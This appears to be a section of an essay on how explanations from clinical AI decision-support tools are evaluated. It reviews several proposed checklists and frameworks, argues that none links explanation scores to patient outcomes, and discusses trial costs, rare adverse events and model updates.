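Several groups have proposed standards for evaluating explanations, but the most detailed clinical one does not require developers to measure outcomes. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items for developers to report. Clinicians use four-point scales to rate how relevant, coherent and actionable an explanation is. Other items cover correctness, confidence and consistency. For images, the suggested measures of correctness are hit rate and intersection over union.

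None of the checklist's 14 items covers the number of wrong decisions, the time taken or harm to patients. Actionability comes closest, but a clinician's opinion that an explanation could support a decision doesn't measure the decision itself. The checklist does require developers to state what the explanation is for, so a later researcher can tell which outcome to measure.

Brankovic and colleagues advise developers to show users only highly relevant, actionable variables, but this could make errors harder to catch. If a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a scanner mark, hiding it would make the explanation look more sensible and remove the sign of a problem.

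Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, come closer to requiring a link with outcomes. Their proposed framework has four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They define usefulness as the explanation's effect on task performance. Their case study, which uses synthetic mammograms, evaluates only the first three criteria. A developer who followed that example could fill in most of the scorecard without testing any users. If developers reported all four, researchers could compare the first three with task performance across products.

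*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, sets out a broader set of criteria. It includes the performance of the human-AI team but leaves its measurement "vague on purpose" because it depends on the task. For explanations meant to help experts improve a model, the report recommends comparing the improvement with and without explanations. That comparison would test whether having explanations improves an outcome, but not whether higher-quality explanations improve it more. The report also describes faithfulness as likely to correlate with improved performance, an assumption that a validity study would have to test.

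For audits, the report gives priority to understanding, fidelity and stability, and treats team performance and reliance as irrelevant. This is reasonable because an auditor needs a true account of the model more than a helpful one. But auditors can still make wrong decisions, so researchers could plant faults in some models and compare how many of the faults auditors find with higher-scoring and lower-scoring explanations.

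*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for evaluating AI in general. Standalone benchmarks screen basic abilities, simulated teams allow quick design improvements, and studies with real participants test systems close to deployment. The last tier measures what people achieve with the AI, so it could supply the outcomes that explanation research lacks. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that researchers need to know what a proxy measures before they optimise it. However, the proposal doesn't require results in the lower tiers to predict results with real participants, so an explanation score could remain in use as a screening test without anyone showing that it predicts them.

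So none of the four requires evidence that a score is linked to outcomes before the score is used. It would help if developers reported the measured relation between the score and users' errors, with its confidence interval, the kind of user and the AI's accuracy. If the relation hasn't been measured, they could write "untested".

### Cost, rare events and changing models

Sharing materials would reduce the cost of these studies, which is the obvious objection to them. For example, a common set of X-rays with wrong flags and graded heatmaps would spare each team from making its own. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by proposing shared platforms, simulated users for early work and real participants only where the decision is important.

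A hospital with one product should test that product's explanations directly with its doctors instead of trying to validate a score, because direct testing would be cheaper and more informative. Validation is worth the money only if many developers will then use the score in place of their own experiments, so it makes more sense for public funders, regulators or a group of companies to pay for it.

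The rarity of adverse events is a stronger objection, because injuries to patients can't be measured in simulations or vignettes. One solution is to study patients at higher risk. If adverse events occur in 15% of the patients whom the AI flags, detecting the same relative reduction, to 13.5%, requires about 8,500 patients per arm instead of 28,400, before adjusting for clustering. The result would apply only to flagged patients, so a separate check would have to cover patients whom the AI should have flagged but didn't.

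Researchers can also report how much harm the trial rules out. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, since the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. A limit that low may be reassuring for a minor complication but not for a fatal one. Finding no significant difference in deaths doesn't show that the explanations are safe unless the confidence interval excludes an unacceptable increase.

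A long trial may also outlast the AI model it started with. Freezing the model is simplest, but this becomes hard to defend if a much better version appears or the old one turns out to have a fault. Alternatively, the team can update both arms on the same day, record which version produced each flag, and analyse the versions separately as well as together. Randomisation keeps the comparison fair within each version, although each will have fewer patients. Before each update, the team should recalculate the scores and write down a new prediction. It can then repeat a small set of vignettes with the new version to find out within weeks whether the relation between score and error still holds.
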